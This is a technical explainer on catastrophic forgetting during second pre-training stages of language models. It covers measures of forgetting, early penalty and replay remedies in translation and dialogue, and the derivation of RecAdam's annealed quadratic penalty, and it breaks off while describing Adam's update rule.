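# Catastrophic forgetting in the second pre-training stage of generative language models, and RecAdam-style regularisers

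## Second pre-training stages and how forgetting is measured

A language model is a neural network that learns the patterns of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers usually train one in stages, starting with pre-training on a large general corpus, which costs the most, and ending with fine-tuning on labelled examples of the model's eventual task. Many developers now add a second pre-training stage in between, which continues the training on a narrower corpus or a related task. This stage can teach the model about subjects that the general corpus covered thinly, such as medicine or programming, but it can also destroy abilities the model already had. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting and have studied it in neural networks since at least 1989.

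Training on the old data again would help, but few people outside the original developer have that data. In *Recall and Learn*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020) proposed RecAdam, an optimiser that doesn't need it. RecAdam pulls the weights toward their values at the end of pre-training and gradually weakens this pull. They built it for models that classify text. Later work applied it to models that generate text, which differ from classifiers in structure and in how they learn.

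### Three kinds of model and what they learn first

All these models are Transformers, networks that build a representation of each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens around it.

An encoder-only model such as BERT uses the context on both sides of a token and outputs representations, which a small added layer can turn into a label. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the model to recover the originals. Such a model makes one prediction per token or one for the whole text, which is enough for classification but not for translation or summarisation.

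An encoder-decoder model reads the input with one network and writes the output, token by token, with another. Its first-stage objective is to rebuild corrupted text. *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) replaced stretches of text with a single mask symbol each, shuffled the sentences, and trained the model to write out the whole original document. One symbol can stand for several words or for none, so the model has to predict how much is missing. T5, the model from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), outputs only the missing pieces, which reduces the computation needed for training.

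A decoder-only model such as GPT-2 has no separate reading network. It uses only the tokens to the left and predicts the next one. For a text of T tokens, the training loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Most large models since GPT-2 have this form.

| Model | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
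| Encoder-only (BERT) | my dog is ____ | hairy |
| Encoder-decoder (BART) | Thank you ____ me to your party ____ week. | Thank you for inviting me to your party last week. |
| Encoder-decoder (T5) | Thank you ____ me to your party ____ week. | for inviting; last |
| Decoder-only (GPT-2) | Thank you for inviting me to your | party |

The blanks stand for special symbols. T5 uses a different symbol for each gap and repeats it in the output to show which gap each piece of text fills.

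### Why developers run a second stage

A general corpus goes out of date. *When to Review* (2026) lists changing facts, evolving software and newly available domain text as reasons to keep training a finished model, and notes that this costs less than starting again. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work from 2020 to early 2026, treats continued pre-training as one of the three main settings in which developers update large models and catalogues 21 methods for it.

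The practice has also become routine for the largest models, where it is usually called "mid-training". *ZGCM-1* (2026) defines mid-training as continued pre-training aimed at particular capabilities. The models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) go through four such stages between pre-training and the final training steps. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) names four current coding models, including GLM-5 and Composer 2, that were mid-trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

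The experiments with RecAdam are far smaller, and they use three sorts of second stage. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, defined DAPT and TAPT for classifiers. Yu, Liu and Fung (2021), in *AdaptSum*, took both over for summarisation with BART and added SDPT. Their task of summarising emails shows the difference:

- **Domain-adaptive pre-training (DAPT)** continues the first-stage objective on a large body of unlabelled text from the target field. For emails this was 705 MB of text from the Enron archive.
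- **Task-adaptive pre-training (TAPT)** continues the same objective on the task's own unlabelled inputs, here 14 MB of the kind of email that the model will later summarise.
- **Source-domain pre-training (SDPT)** uses labelled data for the same task from another field, here news articles with their summaries. The objective changes: the model now practises summarising instead of rebuilding corrupted text.

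Gururangan and colleagues ran their tests on RoBERTa, an encoder-only successor to BERT, using eight classification tasks from four fields. DAPT raised the score on seven tasks and left the eighth unchanged. The largest gain was in labelling why one computational-linguistics paper cites another, where F1 (a score out of 100 that balances missed labels against false ones) rose from 63.0 to 75.4. But that test set had only 139 examples, and the baseline's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 between runs. TAPT improved all eight tasks and beat DAPT on five, and in one comparison it trained nearly 60 times faster.

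The second-stage corpus had to suit the task. When the team ran the second stage on text from an unrelated field, five of the eight scores fell below those of RoBERTa with no second stage. TAPT on one task could likewise hurt another task in the same field. RoBERTa scored 2.2 points lower on a task about chemicals and proteins when its second stage used sentences from a different biomedical task instead of the task's own. These results are for classifiers from 2020, and Yu and colleagues later found DAPT less dependable for summarisation.

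### Why further training erases ability

Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. In the second stage the loss covers only the new data, so nothing protects weights that matter a great deal for the old data. Chen and colleagues contrast this with joint training on both sets of data, where the objective always includes the loss on the old data and so penalises increases in it.

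A model with a single weight w shows the effect. Let the old loss be (w − 2)² and the new loss (w − 6)². Pre-training ends at w = 2, where the old loss is zero. The gradient of the new loss is 2(w − 6), so a learning rate of 0.25 halves the distance to 6 at every step.

| Step | w | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 12.25 |
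| Limit | 6 | 0 | 16 |

The best compromise, w = 4, comes up after one step, and training goes straight past it.

In this example, no value of w minimises both losses. With more weights, it may be possible to minimise both, but ordinary training can still cause forgetting. Suppose we add a second weight v that doesn't affect the old loss, let the new loss be (w + v − 6)², and start from w = 2 and v = 0. Setting v to 4 and leaving w alone would minimise the new loss without raising the old one, but the new loss is equally low whenever w and v sum to 6. Its gradient is the same for both weights, so training moves them equally and stops at w = 4 and v = 2, where the old loss is 4.

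Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, saw the same thing in a Transformer with 2 million weights. They trained it on four digit tasks in turn: adding, reversing, sorting, and adding modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned the next one. They also found cases closer to the one-weight example. A model with 6 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, had so little spare capacity that it could not learn more Spanish without getting worse at English, even when the loss included a term for the old data.

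### Four measures of forgetting

**Loss on old data** is the most direct measure of forgetting. It compares the first-stage loss on held-out general text before and after the second stage. In an appendix, Gururangan and colleagues report that RoBERTa's loss on text resembling its original corpus was 1.19 before DAPT. It rose to 1.33 after DAPT on news, 1.63 after biomedical papers, 1.82 after computer science papers and 2.07 after product reviews. They had to use similar text because the original corpus was never released in full. Marek and colleagues point out that the original training data is also not fully available for most open models today.

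**Tests of old knowledge** check what the model can still do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained language models on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then measured the drop on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Benchmark scores are closer than a loss to what users care about, but they cover only what the benchmarks test. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which overall accuracy held steady while the model lost many correct answers and gained others.

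**Final task score** is the model's performance on the target task after fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues compared summaries with and without RecAdam in the second stage, and took a better score as a sign of less forgetting. But the score combines the effects of what the model lost in the second stage, what it learned there and what fine-tuning restored. For example, the computer-science version of RoBERTa gained 12 points on the citation task even though its loss on general text rose by more than half. A falling score doesn't necessarily mean the model forgot much either, since an ill-chosen corpus can teach it something unhelpful without erasing much.

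In their analysis of forgetting, Chen and colleagues plotted the **Euclidean distance between old and new weights**, √(Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²), where θ* stands for the original parameters. This measure needs no old data and takes very little computation. But a network can tolerate large changes in some weights and hardly any in others. In the two-weight example, the harmless solution is a distance of 4 from the starting point, while the one that forgets is only 2.8 away. RecAdam's penalty acts on this same distance, so a small distance shows that the penalty kept the weights close to their original values, but not whether the model kept any of its abilities.

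Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well weight distance predicts forgetting. They trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it did on the clothing. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some large shifts did no harm, while some small ones did. One of the three was a version of Euclidean distance that weights each parameter by its importance for the old task, and it explained only 58%. Plain Euclidean distance was not among them.

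The change in the model's output probabilities on the new task was a much better predictor in the same experiment, explaining 96% of the variation in forgetting, and it still explained 71% in language models. This relationship may not hold everywhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between output change and forgetting across the models, methods and datasets it tested.

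Three scores come up repeatedly in the experiments on text-generating models:

- **Perplexity** is the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower is better.
- **ROUGE-1** measures the overlap in single words between a generated summary and a reference summary written by a person.
- **Exact match** is the percentage of generated answers that are identical to the reference answer.

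### Three families of remedy

Penalties add a term to the loss that grows as the weights move away from their original values. Replay mixes old training data, or substitute text, into the new data. Methods with added parameters freeze the original weights and train new modules alongside them.

Replay has become the usual choice for second pre-training stages. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* calls it the most widely adopted defence, and it is the largest category among the 21 methods in the 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues. They report that including 5–15% old data consistently preserves general ability. Actual recipes vary more than that. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training stage that gave the original pre-training mixture half of the sampling weight, while *ZGCM-1* describes lowering the replayed share from 13% to 9% during training.

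Weight penalties have become rare by comparison. The survey's table of continued pre-training methods has no column for them, and only one of the 18 fine-tuning methods it lists uses a penalty, in combination with replay. According to the survey, one reason is that the classical penalties need an estimate of how much each weight matters to the old task, which takes too much computation for models with billions of weights. RecAdam avoids this computation by applying the same penalty strength to every weight.

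## Early penalties in encoder-decoder models: translation and dialogue

RecAdam's uniform penalty had precedents in text generation. Between 2017 and 2020, three teams working on machine translation and one working on dialogue used penalties to keep encoder-decoder models close to their old weights. All four did this during fine-tuning, not in a second pre-training stage.

### Machine translation

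A translation model learns from pairs of sentences, which are scarce in most specialised fields. Developers therefore train it on a large general collection and then fine-tune it on whatever the field can offer. Miceli Barone, Haddow and colleagues (2017), in *Regularization techniques for fine-tuning in neural machine translation*, wanted to stop such a model from overfitting, that is, from fitting the few specialised sentences so closely that it translates other sentences from the same field worse. They added a quadratic penalty to the loss:

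total loss = loss on new data + γ · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

As before, θ* stands for the original parameters. The penalty coefficient γ sets how strongly the parameters are pulled toward θ* and stays constant throughout training. The idea for the penalty came from a 2006 system for restoring capital letters.

The team tested the penalty on recurrent networks, the design that preceded the Transformer. After general training on 7.9 million sentence pairs for German and 4.1 million for Russian, they fine-tuned the networks on about 200,000 pairs from TED talks. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The penalty raised the average score from 31.20 to 31.25 for German and from 18.67 to 18.91 for Russian, and only the Russian gain was statistically significant. Adding dropout, which randomly disables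 parts of the network during training, increased the gains to 0.28 for German and 0.43 for Russian. All the test sentences came from TED talks, so the scores don't measure how much the models forgot from their general training.

Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation*, fine-tuned recurrent models on patent abstracts and then tested them again on general text such as news and film subtitles. Their penalty was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which multiplies each weight's squared change by an estimate of how much the old task depends on that weight. For models of this size, computing the estimates from 500,000 general sentences took less than an hour on one graphics card.

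The study compared EWC with a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities on the patent data. For each method, it searched over learning rates and penalty strengths and reported the best general-text score among the settings that matched plain fine-tuning on patent translation.

| BLEU on general text | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Output penalty | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
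| English to German | 24.2 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| German to English | 29.6 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| English to Russian | 23.3 | 8.1 | 11.8 | 16.8 |
| Russian to English | 28.6 | 10.4 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| English to Chinese | 39.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 24.1 |
| Chinese to English | 43.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 28.7 |

Plain fine-tuning reduced the general score by 64% to 85%. EWC recovered more than half of that loss in every translation direction, and 85% of it from German to English, without lowering the patent score. This is strong evidence that a weight penalty can preserve an old ability in a text-generating model. But Thompson and colleagues did not test a penalty of equal strength on every weight, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit came from the importance estimates.

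A penalty can also preserve an ability that doesn't suit the new task. In *Unsupervised Pretraining for Neural Machine Translation Using Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Variš and Bojar (2020) pre-trained the encoder and decoder of a Transformer translator as separate language models, each predicting the next word from the words before it. They then trained the translator on Basque and English sentence pairs, using EWC to keep the encoder, the decoder or both close to their pre-trained weights. A translator with no pre-training scored 15.68 BLEU. Pre-training the decoder and applying EWC to it gave 15.91, while doing the same to the encoder gave 10.77.

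Their explanation is that a translator's encoder needs the words on both sides of each token, and the penalty held it to a task that uses only the words on the left. Consistent with this, the score was still only 13.96 when they dropped the weight penalty and instead kept training the encoder on the old task with the original text. However, they list no score for a pre-trained encoder left free to change, so the starting weights may have caused some of the damage.

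### Two remedies for a dialogue model

In *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in the Pretrain-Finetuning of Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2019) applied the uniform penalty to a Transformer and compared it with replay. They published a revised version in 2021 as *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*.

Their model had six encoder and six decoder layers. They pre-trained it from scratch on 100 million sentences of news, making 20 passes through the data. The encoder read the preceding sentences of an article and the decoder wrote the next one, a task fairly similar to replying in a conversation. They then fine-tuned the model separately on three dialogue datasets: Dailydialog (written everyday conversations, 1.3 million words), Switchboard (telephone calls, 1.2 million words) and Cornell Movie (film scripts, 4.5 million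 words).

He and colleagues note that a dialogue model doesn't have to stay good at news, so a higher loss on news is not a failure in itself. They asked whether fine-tuning also erased knowledge of the world and the ability to use what the other person has just said, both of which a conversation needs.

One of their two remedies was the same quadratic penalty that Miceli Barone and colleagues had used, with five values of γ from 0.00001 to 0.1. In the two-weight example from the previous section, plain training ended with an old loss of 4 and a new loss of 0. With γ = 1, training stops at w = 3.33 and v = 1.33, where both losses are 1.78. The penalty reduces forgetting only by limiting how much the model learns. Because it treats all weights alike, training still misses the harmless solution of moving v alone.

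The other remedy, mix-review, is a form of replay that adds a random sample of the pre-training data to the training set in each epoch (one pass through the dialogue data). The mix ratio sets the size of the first sample relative to the dialogue data, and the decay shrinks the sample after each epoch. With N dialogue utterances, ratio r and decay d, epoch k includes N · r · dᵏ⁻¹ pre-training utterances. In an example from He and colleagues, 100,000 dialogue utterances, a ratio of 4 and a decay of 0.9 give 400,000 pre-training utterances in the first epoch and 360,000 in the second. The table continues the series and adds a decay of 0.7, which they used for one of their plots.

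| Epoch | Old utterances, decay 0.9 | Share of the epoch | Old utterances, decay 0.7 | Share of the epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 80% | 400,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 360,000 | 78% | 280,000 | 74% |
| 3 | 324,000 | 76% | 196,000 | 66% |
| 4 | 291,600 | 74% | 137,200 | 58% |
| 5 | 262,440 | 72% | 96,040 | 49% |

These shares are far above the 5–15% typical of second pre-training stages today, mainly because the dialogue sets are so small. For Dailydialog, mix-review drew on only 2% of the pre-training data in total. He and colleagues say it needs an amount of compute comparable to plain fine-tuning, although the first epoch in their example has five times as many utterances.

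Mix-review uses less of the pre-training data as training goes on, and RecAdam later similarly weakened a penalty over time. The penalty in the dialogue experiments stays at a constant strength. Those experiments also included higher dropout and freezing the lower layers, which had little or no benefit.

### What perplexity missed

The pre-trained model had a perplexity of 17.33 on held-out news. Its loss on news rose steeply during plain fine-tuning on Dailydialog but stayed close to its starting level with mix-review (ratio 4, decay 0.7). He et al. show this as curves and give no final figures. They also plot a run with the penalty at γ = 0.1, which reduced overfitting to the dialogue data, but by less than mix-review did.

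To test knowledge, they took 365 terms that had trended on Google in 2016, such as "iPhone 7" and "Deadpool", each with a short description. They put each term into simple prompts, some worded like news and some like a question in conversation, and sampled ten outputs per prompt. They scored the outputs against the descriptions with BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and word pairs, here on a scale of 0 to 1.

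| | Perplexity: Dailydialog | Switchboard | Cornell | BLEU-2: Dailydialog | Switchboard | Cornell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 24.83 | 51.14 | 49.48 | 0.124 | 0.032 | 0.081 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.54 | 26.37 | 28.06 | 0.162 | 0.187 | 0.207 |
| Constant penalty | 11.19 | 26.25 | 27.80 | 0.226 | 0.203 | 0.285 |
| Mix-review | 11.07 | 25.92 | 27.54 | 0.261 | 0.223 | 0.396 |

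Perplexity is nearly the same in the last three rows. On Dailydialog, the penalty improved it by 3% and mix-review by 4%, and the differences on the other two datasets are smaller. On the knowledge test, the penalty raised the Dailydialog score by 40%, and mix-review raised it by 61%.

One reason is that perplexity averages over every token in the test conversations, and few of those tokens depend on anything the model learned from the news. If one token in a hundred does, and forgetting raises the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss rises by 0.02 and perplexity by 2%, about the size of the differences in the table. The same forgetting would make perplexity more than seven times as high on a test made up only of such tokens.

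The team's method of choosing settings also brings the perplexities closer together. They picked γ, the mix ratio and the decay by perplexity on held-out dialogue, and stopped training when that perplexity began to worsen. The results therefore show each remedy at the setting that worked best on dialogue, which may not be the one that preserved the most earlier knowledge. Thompson and colleagues, by contrast, looked for the best old-task score they could get without lowering the new-task score. The dialogue team did not try a penalty stronger than 0.1, which might have kept more of the model's knowledge.

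In the 2019 version, He and colleagues suspected that mix-review tied the model's behaviour too closely to the old data. In the 2021 version, they argued instead that scoring single replies in such narrow conversations gives retained knowledge little chance to show. Their human ratings fit the later explanation better. Raters, too, could barely tell the Dailydialog models apart when judging single replies. On a scale of 1 to 9, the averages were 6.52 for plain fine-tuning, 6.55 for the penalty and 6.58 for mix-review, with standard deviations of about 0.06.

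The differences became clear once people held eight-turn conversations with the models about the trending terms. The team collected ratings from around 600 conversations per model:

| | Knowledge | Consistency | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.82 | 4.28 | 3.84 |
| Constant penalty | 3.18 | 4.60 | 4.18 |
| Mix-review | 3.40 | 4.75 | 4.27 |

The standard deviations are again 0.05 to 0.06, so mix-review and the penalty both clearly beat plain fine-tuning. Mix-review's lead over the penalty is also clear for knowledge but small for engagingness.

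### How much knowledge the model lost

He and colleagues treat the model's drop on the knowledge test, from 0.347 before fine-tuning to 0.162 after plain fine-tuning on Dailydialog, as evidence of forgetting. But the 0.347 comes from news-style prompts, and the scores after fine-tuning come from conversational ones. On conversational prompts, the pre-trained model scored 0.245, according to an appendix. Measured from that score, plain fine-tuning on Dailydialog lost 0.083 instead of 0.185. Mix-review ended slightly above it, at 0.261, and the penalty slightly below, at 0.226.

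The appendix also has scores on news-style prompts for the models fine-tuned on film scripts. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.207, the penalty 0.202 and mix-review 0.212, all far below 0.347, so both remedies preserved almost nothing on these prompts. The models may have kept the knowledge but learned to give short, chatty replies, which share few words with a news description. Either way, both remedies helped only on conversational prompts for this dataset. Those are the prompts that matter for a dialogue model, but this is a narrower result than preserving what the model learned in pre-training.

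### Sensitivity to context

To test whether the models used what the other person had said, He and colleagues corrupted the input and measured how much perplexity rose. Shuffling the words does not change the perplexity of a model that ignores its input, so a larger rise means the model used the context more.

| Rise in perplexity | Words shuffled | 30% of words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, on news | 110% | 105% |
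| No pre-training, on Dailydialog | 12% | 28% |
| Plain fine-tuning, on Dailydialog | 41% | 64% |
| Constant penalty, on Dailydialog | 26% | 46% |
| Mix-review, on Dailydialog | 60% | 108% |

The penalty did worse than plain fine-tuning on Dailydialog and slightly better on Switchboard and the film scripts, so it did not reliably protect the model's sensitivity to context. Mix-review raised that sensitivity on all three sets, most of all on Dailydialog. The comparison with the pre-trained model is less exact, because the news sentences may depend more on the preceding text than small talk does.

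He et al. found that pre-trained dialogue models were easier to provoke into hostile replies than models without pre-training, and attributed this to the pre-trained models' greater sensitivity to context.

### Close in weights, different in behaviour

To find out why the penalty preserved less than mix-review, He and colleagues drew two maps of their models with UMAP, a method that places similar items near each other on a plane. The fine-tuned models lay very close to the pre-trained models they had started from on the map of weights. On the map of output probabilities for news and dialogue, the models with standard fine-tuning lay well away from the pre-trained ones, while those trained with mix-review stayed near them.

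A penalty on distance does little to prevent a change in behaviour that requires only a small movement of the weights. Its gradient for each weight is 2γ(θᵢ − θᵢ*), which is small when the weight has moved only a little, however much that movement affects behaviour. The UMAP maps are only suggestive, because UMAP can distort distances, but they are consistent with the other tests.

Later work gives this explanation some support. Shenfeld and colleagues used a digit-classification task in which many labellings were equally correct, and worked out which one would change the model's outputs least. Training on that labelling caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. They also note that EWC can be seen as an approximate penalty on output change. This might help explain why EWC did so well in translation while the uniform penalty was weaker in dialogue, but the experiments differ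 in too many other ways to be sure.

Closeness in outputs is also an unreliable guide to forgetting, at least when measured only on the new data. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the comparison with two language models of 7 and 8 billion weights. On one training set, larger output changes went with more forgetting, as expected. On a set of biomedical questions, the relationship was often reversed, although each correlation used only six data points. The translation results also suggest that closeness on the new data is not enough. The output penalty that Thompson and colleagues tested held the model to its old behaviour on patents, but in the two Chinese directions it regained none of the lost ability on general text.

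## How RecAdam works

RecAdam uses the same quadratic penalty that He and colleagues tried on their dialogue model, but fades it out over time and keeps it separate from the scaling that Adam applies to gradients. Chen and colleagues also justified the penalty in a new way, arguing that under certain assumptions it approximates the loss on the old data, which they could not compute.

### From the old loss to a penalty

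Their starting point is joint training on both tasks:

Loss = λ · Loss_T + (1 − λ) · Loss_S

Loss_T is the loss on the new (target) task, Loss_S is the loss on the old (source) task, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that balances them. Chen and colleagues looked for a substitute for Loss_S that needs only the original parameters θ*.

They begin by writing the old loss as a negative log posterior:

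Loss_S = −log p(θ | D_S)

Here D_S is the old data, and the posterior p(θ | D_S) is the probability of each setting of the weights given that data. By Bayes' rule, this loss equals −log p(D_S | θ) − log p(θ) plus a constant. The first term is the ordinary pre-training loss, summed over all the old data. The second represents any preference among weights before training, such as a preference for small ones.

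The next step is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the loss near θ* with a parabola:

−log p(θ | D_S) ≈ −log p(θ* | D_S) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The value at θ* is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Such an expansion normally also has a slope term, gᵀ(θ − θ*), where g is the gradient at θ*. Chen and colleagues leave it out because they assume pre-training ended at a minimum, where the gradient is zero.

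The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For BERT-base, with 108 million weights, that makes nearly 12 quadrillion entries. Chen and colleagues therefore replace it with the Fisher information F, which needs only first derivatives:

F = E[∇log p(x) ∇log p(x)ᵀ], and H ≈ N · F + H_prior

E is an average over the old data, N is the number of old examples, and H_prior is the curvature of the preference term. For a single weight, F is the average squared slope of the log-probability the model gives an example. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes F as the sensitivity of the model's likelihood to changes in each parameter.

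A model of a coin shows why squared slopes can approximate curvature. The model has one weight w and predicts heads with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). The slope of the log-probability is 1 − p after heads and −p after tails. If the coin does land heads with probability p, the average squared slope is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), which equals the curvature of the loss. This match depends on the model's probabilities being right, and a language model's are only roughly right.

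EWC, the penalty that Thompson and colleagues used for translation, makes a further cut. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They keep only the diagonal of F, which has one number Fᵢ per weight. With H_prior also left out, the old loss becomes

Loss_S ≈ (N/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors the weights to their old values. Fᵢ sets the stiffness of each weight's spring. In the two-weight example from the first section, v has no spring, so training with EWC ends at the harmless solution, w = 2 and v = 4.

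EWC still needs old data to estimate each Fᵢ, and the estimate can take a lot of computation. According to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), the computation needed for the exact diagonal grows with the number of outputs. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary. Averaging over only the tokens that occur in the data, as in the formula above, takes less computation.

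Chen and colleagues had no old data, so their last step gives every weight the same value F. They then combine N · F into one number, the penalty coefficient γ:

Loss_S ≈ (γ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

In theory, γ is the number of pre-training examples times the typical Fisher information of a weight, but in practice it is a hyperparameter, which Chen and colleagues set to 5,000. Their formula includes a factor of ½, so their γ must be twice the γ in the translation team's formula to give the same penalty.

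### Is a released model at a minimum?

Chen and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the pre-trained parameters are at a local minimum of the pre-training loss. This may not hold, because developers usually stop pre-training after a planned amount of computation, not when the gradient reaches zero. RoBERTa's developers kept BERT's architecture, trained it for longer on more text and got a better model, which suggests that BERT still had room to improve.

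If the gradient at θ* isn't zero, the slope term that the penalty omits can matter more than the curvature. For a weight with slope 0.1 and curvature 1, a move of 0.01 raises the old loss by 0.001 through the slope and only 0.00005 through the curvature. A move of −0.01 would lower the old loss, but the penalty is the same in both directions, so it also resists changes that would help both tasks.

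*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) uses this slope directly. For each weight, it multiplies Adam's proposed step by the slope of the loss on examples the model has already mastered, and blocks the step if the product shows that the loss would rise. Small steps therefore cannot raise the loss on those examples. But the method needs such examples, whereas RecAdam needs no old data.

The parabola also approximates the old loss well only near θ*. Chen and colleagues started their main runs from random weights, which are far from θ*, so early in those runs the penalty pulls the weights toward θ* without estimating the old loss.

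### Are all weights equally important?

The Fᵢ are almost certainly not all equal, but the approximation needs only a slightly weaker condition. Chen and colleagues assume that each Fᵢ is independent of the weight θᵢ, which doesn't strictly make the Fᵢ equal. If a weight's importance, Fᵢ, is unrelated to how far the weight moves, then over 108 million weights the sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² would be close to the average F times the total squared distance, so the penalty as a whole could be about right.

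However, each weight's update during training depends on the slope of the penalty for that weight, and the errors in these slopes don't average out. Suppose the old loss rises by ½(100a² + b²) when one weight moves by a and another by b. The average importance is 50.5, so the uniform penalty is ½ · 50.5 · (a² + b²).

| Move | True rise in old loss | Uniform penalty |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
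| a = 0, b = 1 | 0.5 | 25.25 |

Both moves do the same harm, but the penalty for moving the unimportant weight is 100 times as large. The penalty therefore protects the important weight too little and restricts the unimportant one needlessly.

Even EWC's separate importance values ignore interactions between weights. If the old loss depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves that loss unchanged, yet a diagonal penalty like EWC's resists both changes. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) accounted for these interactions and reported considerable gains in test accuracy over diagonal methods, especially on long sequences of datasets. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) also replaces the diagonal with a compact approximation to the full Fisher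 matrix that suits diffusion models. *One Step Learning One Step Review* uses a simpler compromise, pulling the weights of vision models back toward their old values with a strength that varies by layer.

### The earlier L2-SP penalty

RecAdam's penalty has the same form as L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed L2-SP for image-recognition networks in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) to replace the standard L2 penalty, which pulls weights toward zero during fine-tuning and so away from their pre-trained values. L2-SP was much more effective than the standard penalty, and it still helped when they also used early stopping. They recommended it as the standard baseline for transfer learning.

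Li and colleagues also tried weighting the penalty by Fisher information, but this did not improve accuracy on the new task. The result is better evidence for treating all weights equally when a developer wants the best target score than when they want to preserve general ability. EWC's importance values describe the old task, and a network can lose old abilities without getting worse at the new one.

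L2-SP assumes only that a good solution probably lies near the starting point, so it needs no Bayesian derivation. RecAdam's derivation gives the penalty an interpretation, but once every weight has the same importance and γ is a free setting, the formula contains no more information about the old task than L2-SP does, because all of that information is in θ* in both methods. In practice, RecAdam differs by fading the penalty during training and keeping it separate from Adam's scaling.

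### Fading the penalty out

The Bayesian argument supports a penalty that stays at full strength. If the old posterior becomes the starting belief for the new task, the combined loss is Loss_T + Loss_S, and neither part fades. Chen and colleagues depart from this because they care only about performance on the new task. They replace the fixed λ with an annealing coefficient that depends on the training step t:

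Loss = λ(t) · Loss_T + (1 − λ(t)) · Loss_S

λ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

λ follows an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1. The two losses have equal weight at step t0, and k sets how steeply λ rises. Going from λ = 0.01 to λ = 0.99 takes about 9.2/k steps, which is 184 steps for k = 0.05 and about 9 for k = 1.

For very large k, the curve becomes a step at t0, with only the penalty acting before it and only the new task's loss after it. A model that starts at θ* therefore stays there until t0 and then goes through ordinary fine-tuning. As k approaches 0, λ(t) stays at ½ throughout, so the penalty is in effect constant, like L2-SP. Chen and colleagues call this limit multi-task learning, although the model isn't trained on any old task and the penalty stands in for one.

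The main RecAdam experiments used values of t0 from 100 to 1,000 and values of k from 0.05 to 1. Even with the largest t0 and smallest k, λ(t) passes 0.99 by about step 1,092. The BERT runs lasted between 7,800 and 61,360 steps, so the penalty had less than 1% of the weight for at least 86% of every run.

This schedule suits fine-tuning, where old knowledge is useful only if it helps with the new task. It is harder to justify in a second pre-training stage when the developer wants to keep general abilities for their own sake, because the protection against forgetting ends before training does.

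### Why the penalty stays outside Adam's scaling

Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), adjusts the step size for each weight. It keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. With the settings that Chen and colleagues list, the updates are

mₜ = 0.9 · mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 · gₜ

vₜ = 0.999 · vₜ₋₁ + 0.001 · gₜ²

Both averages start at zero, which biases them towards zero, so Adam corrects them to give m̂ and v̂. It then moves each weight by α · m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ cancels the scale of the gradient, so a weight with consistently large gradients and one with consistently small gradients both move by about α per step.

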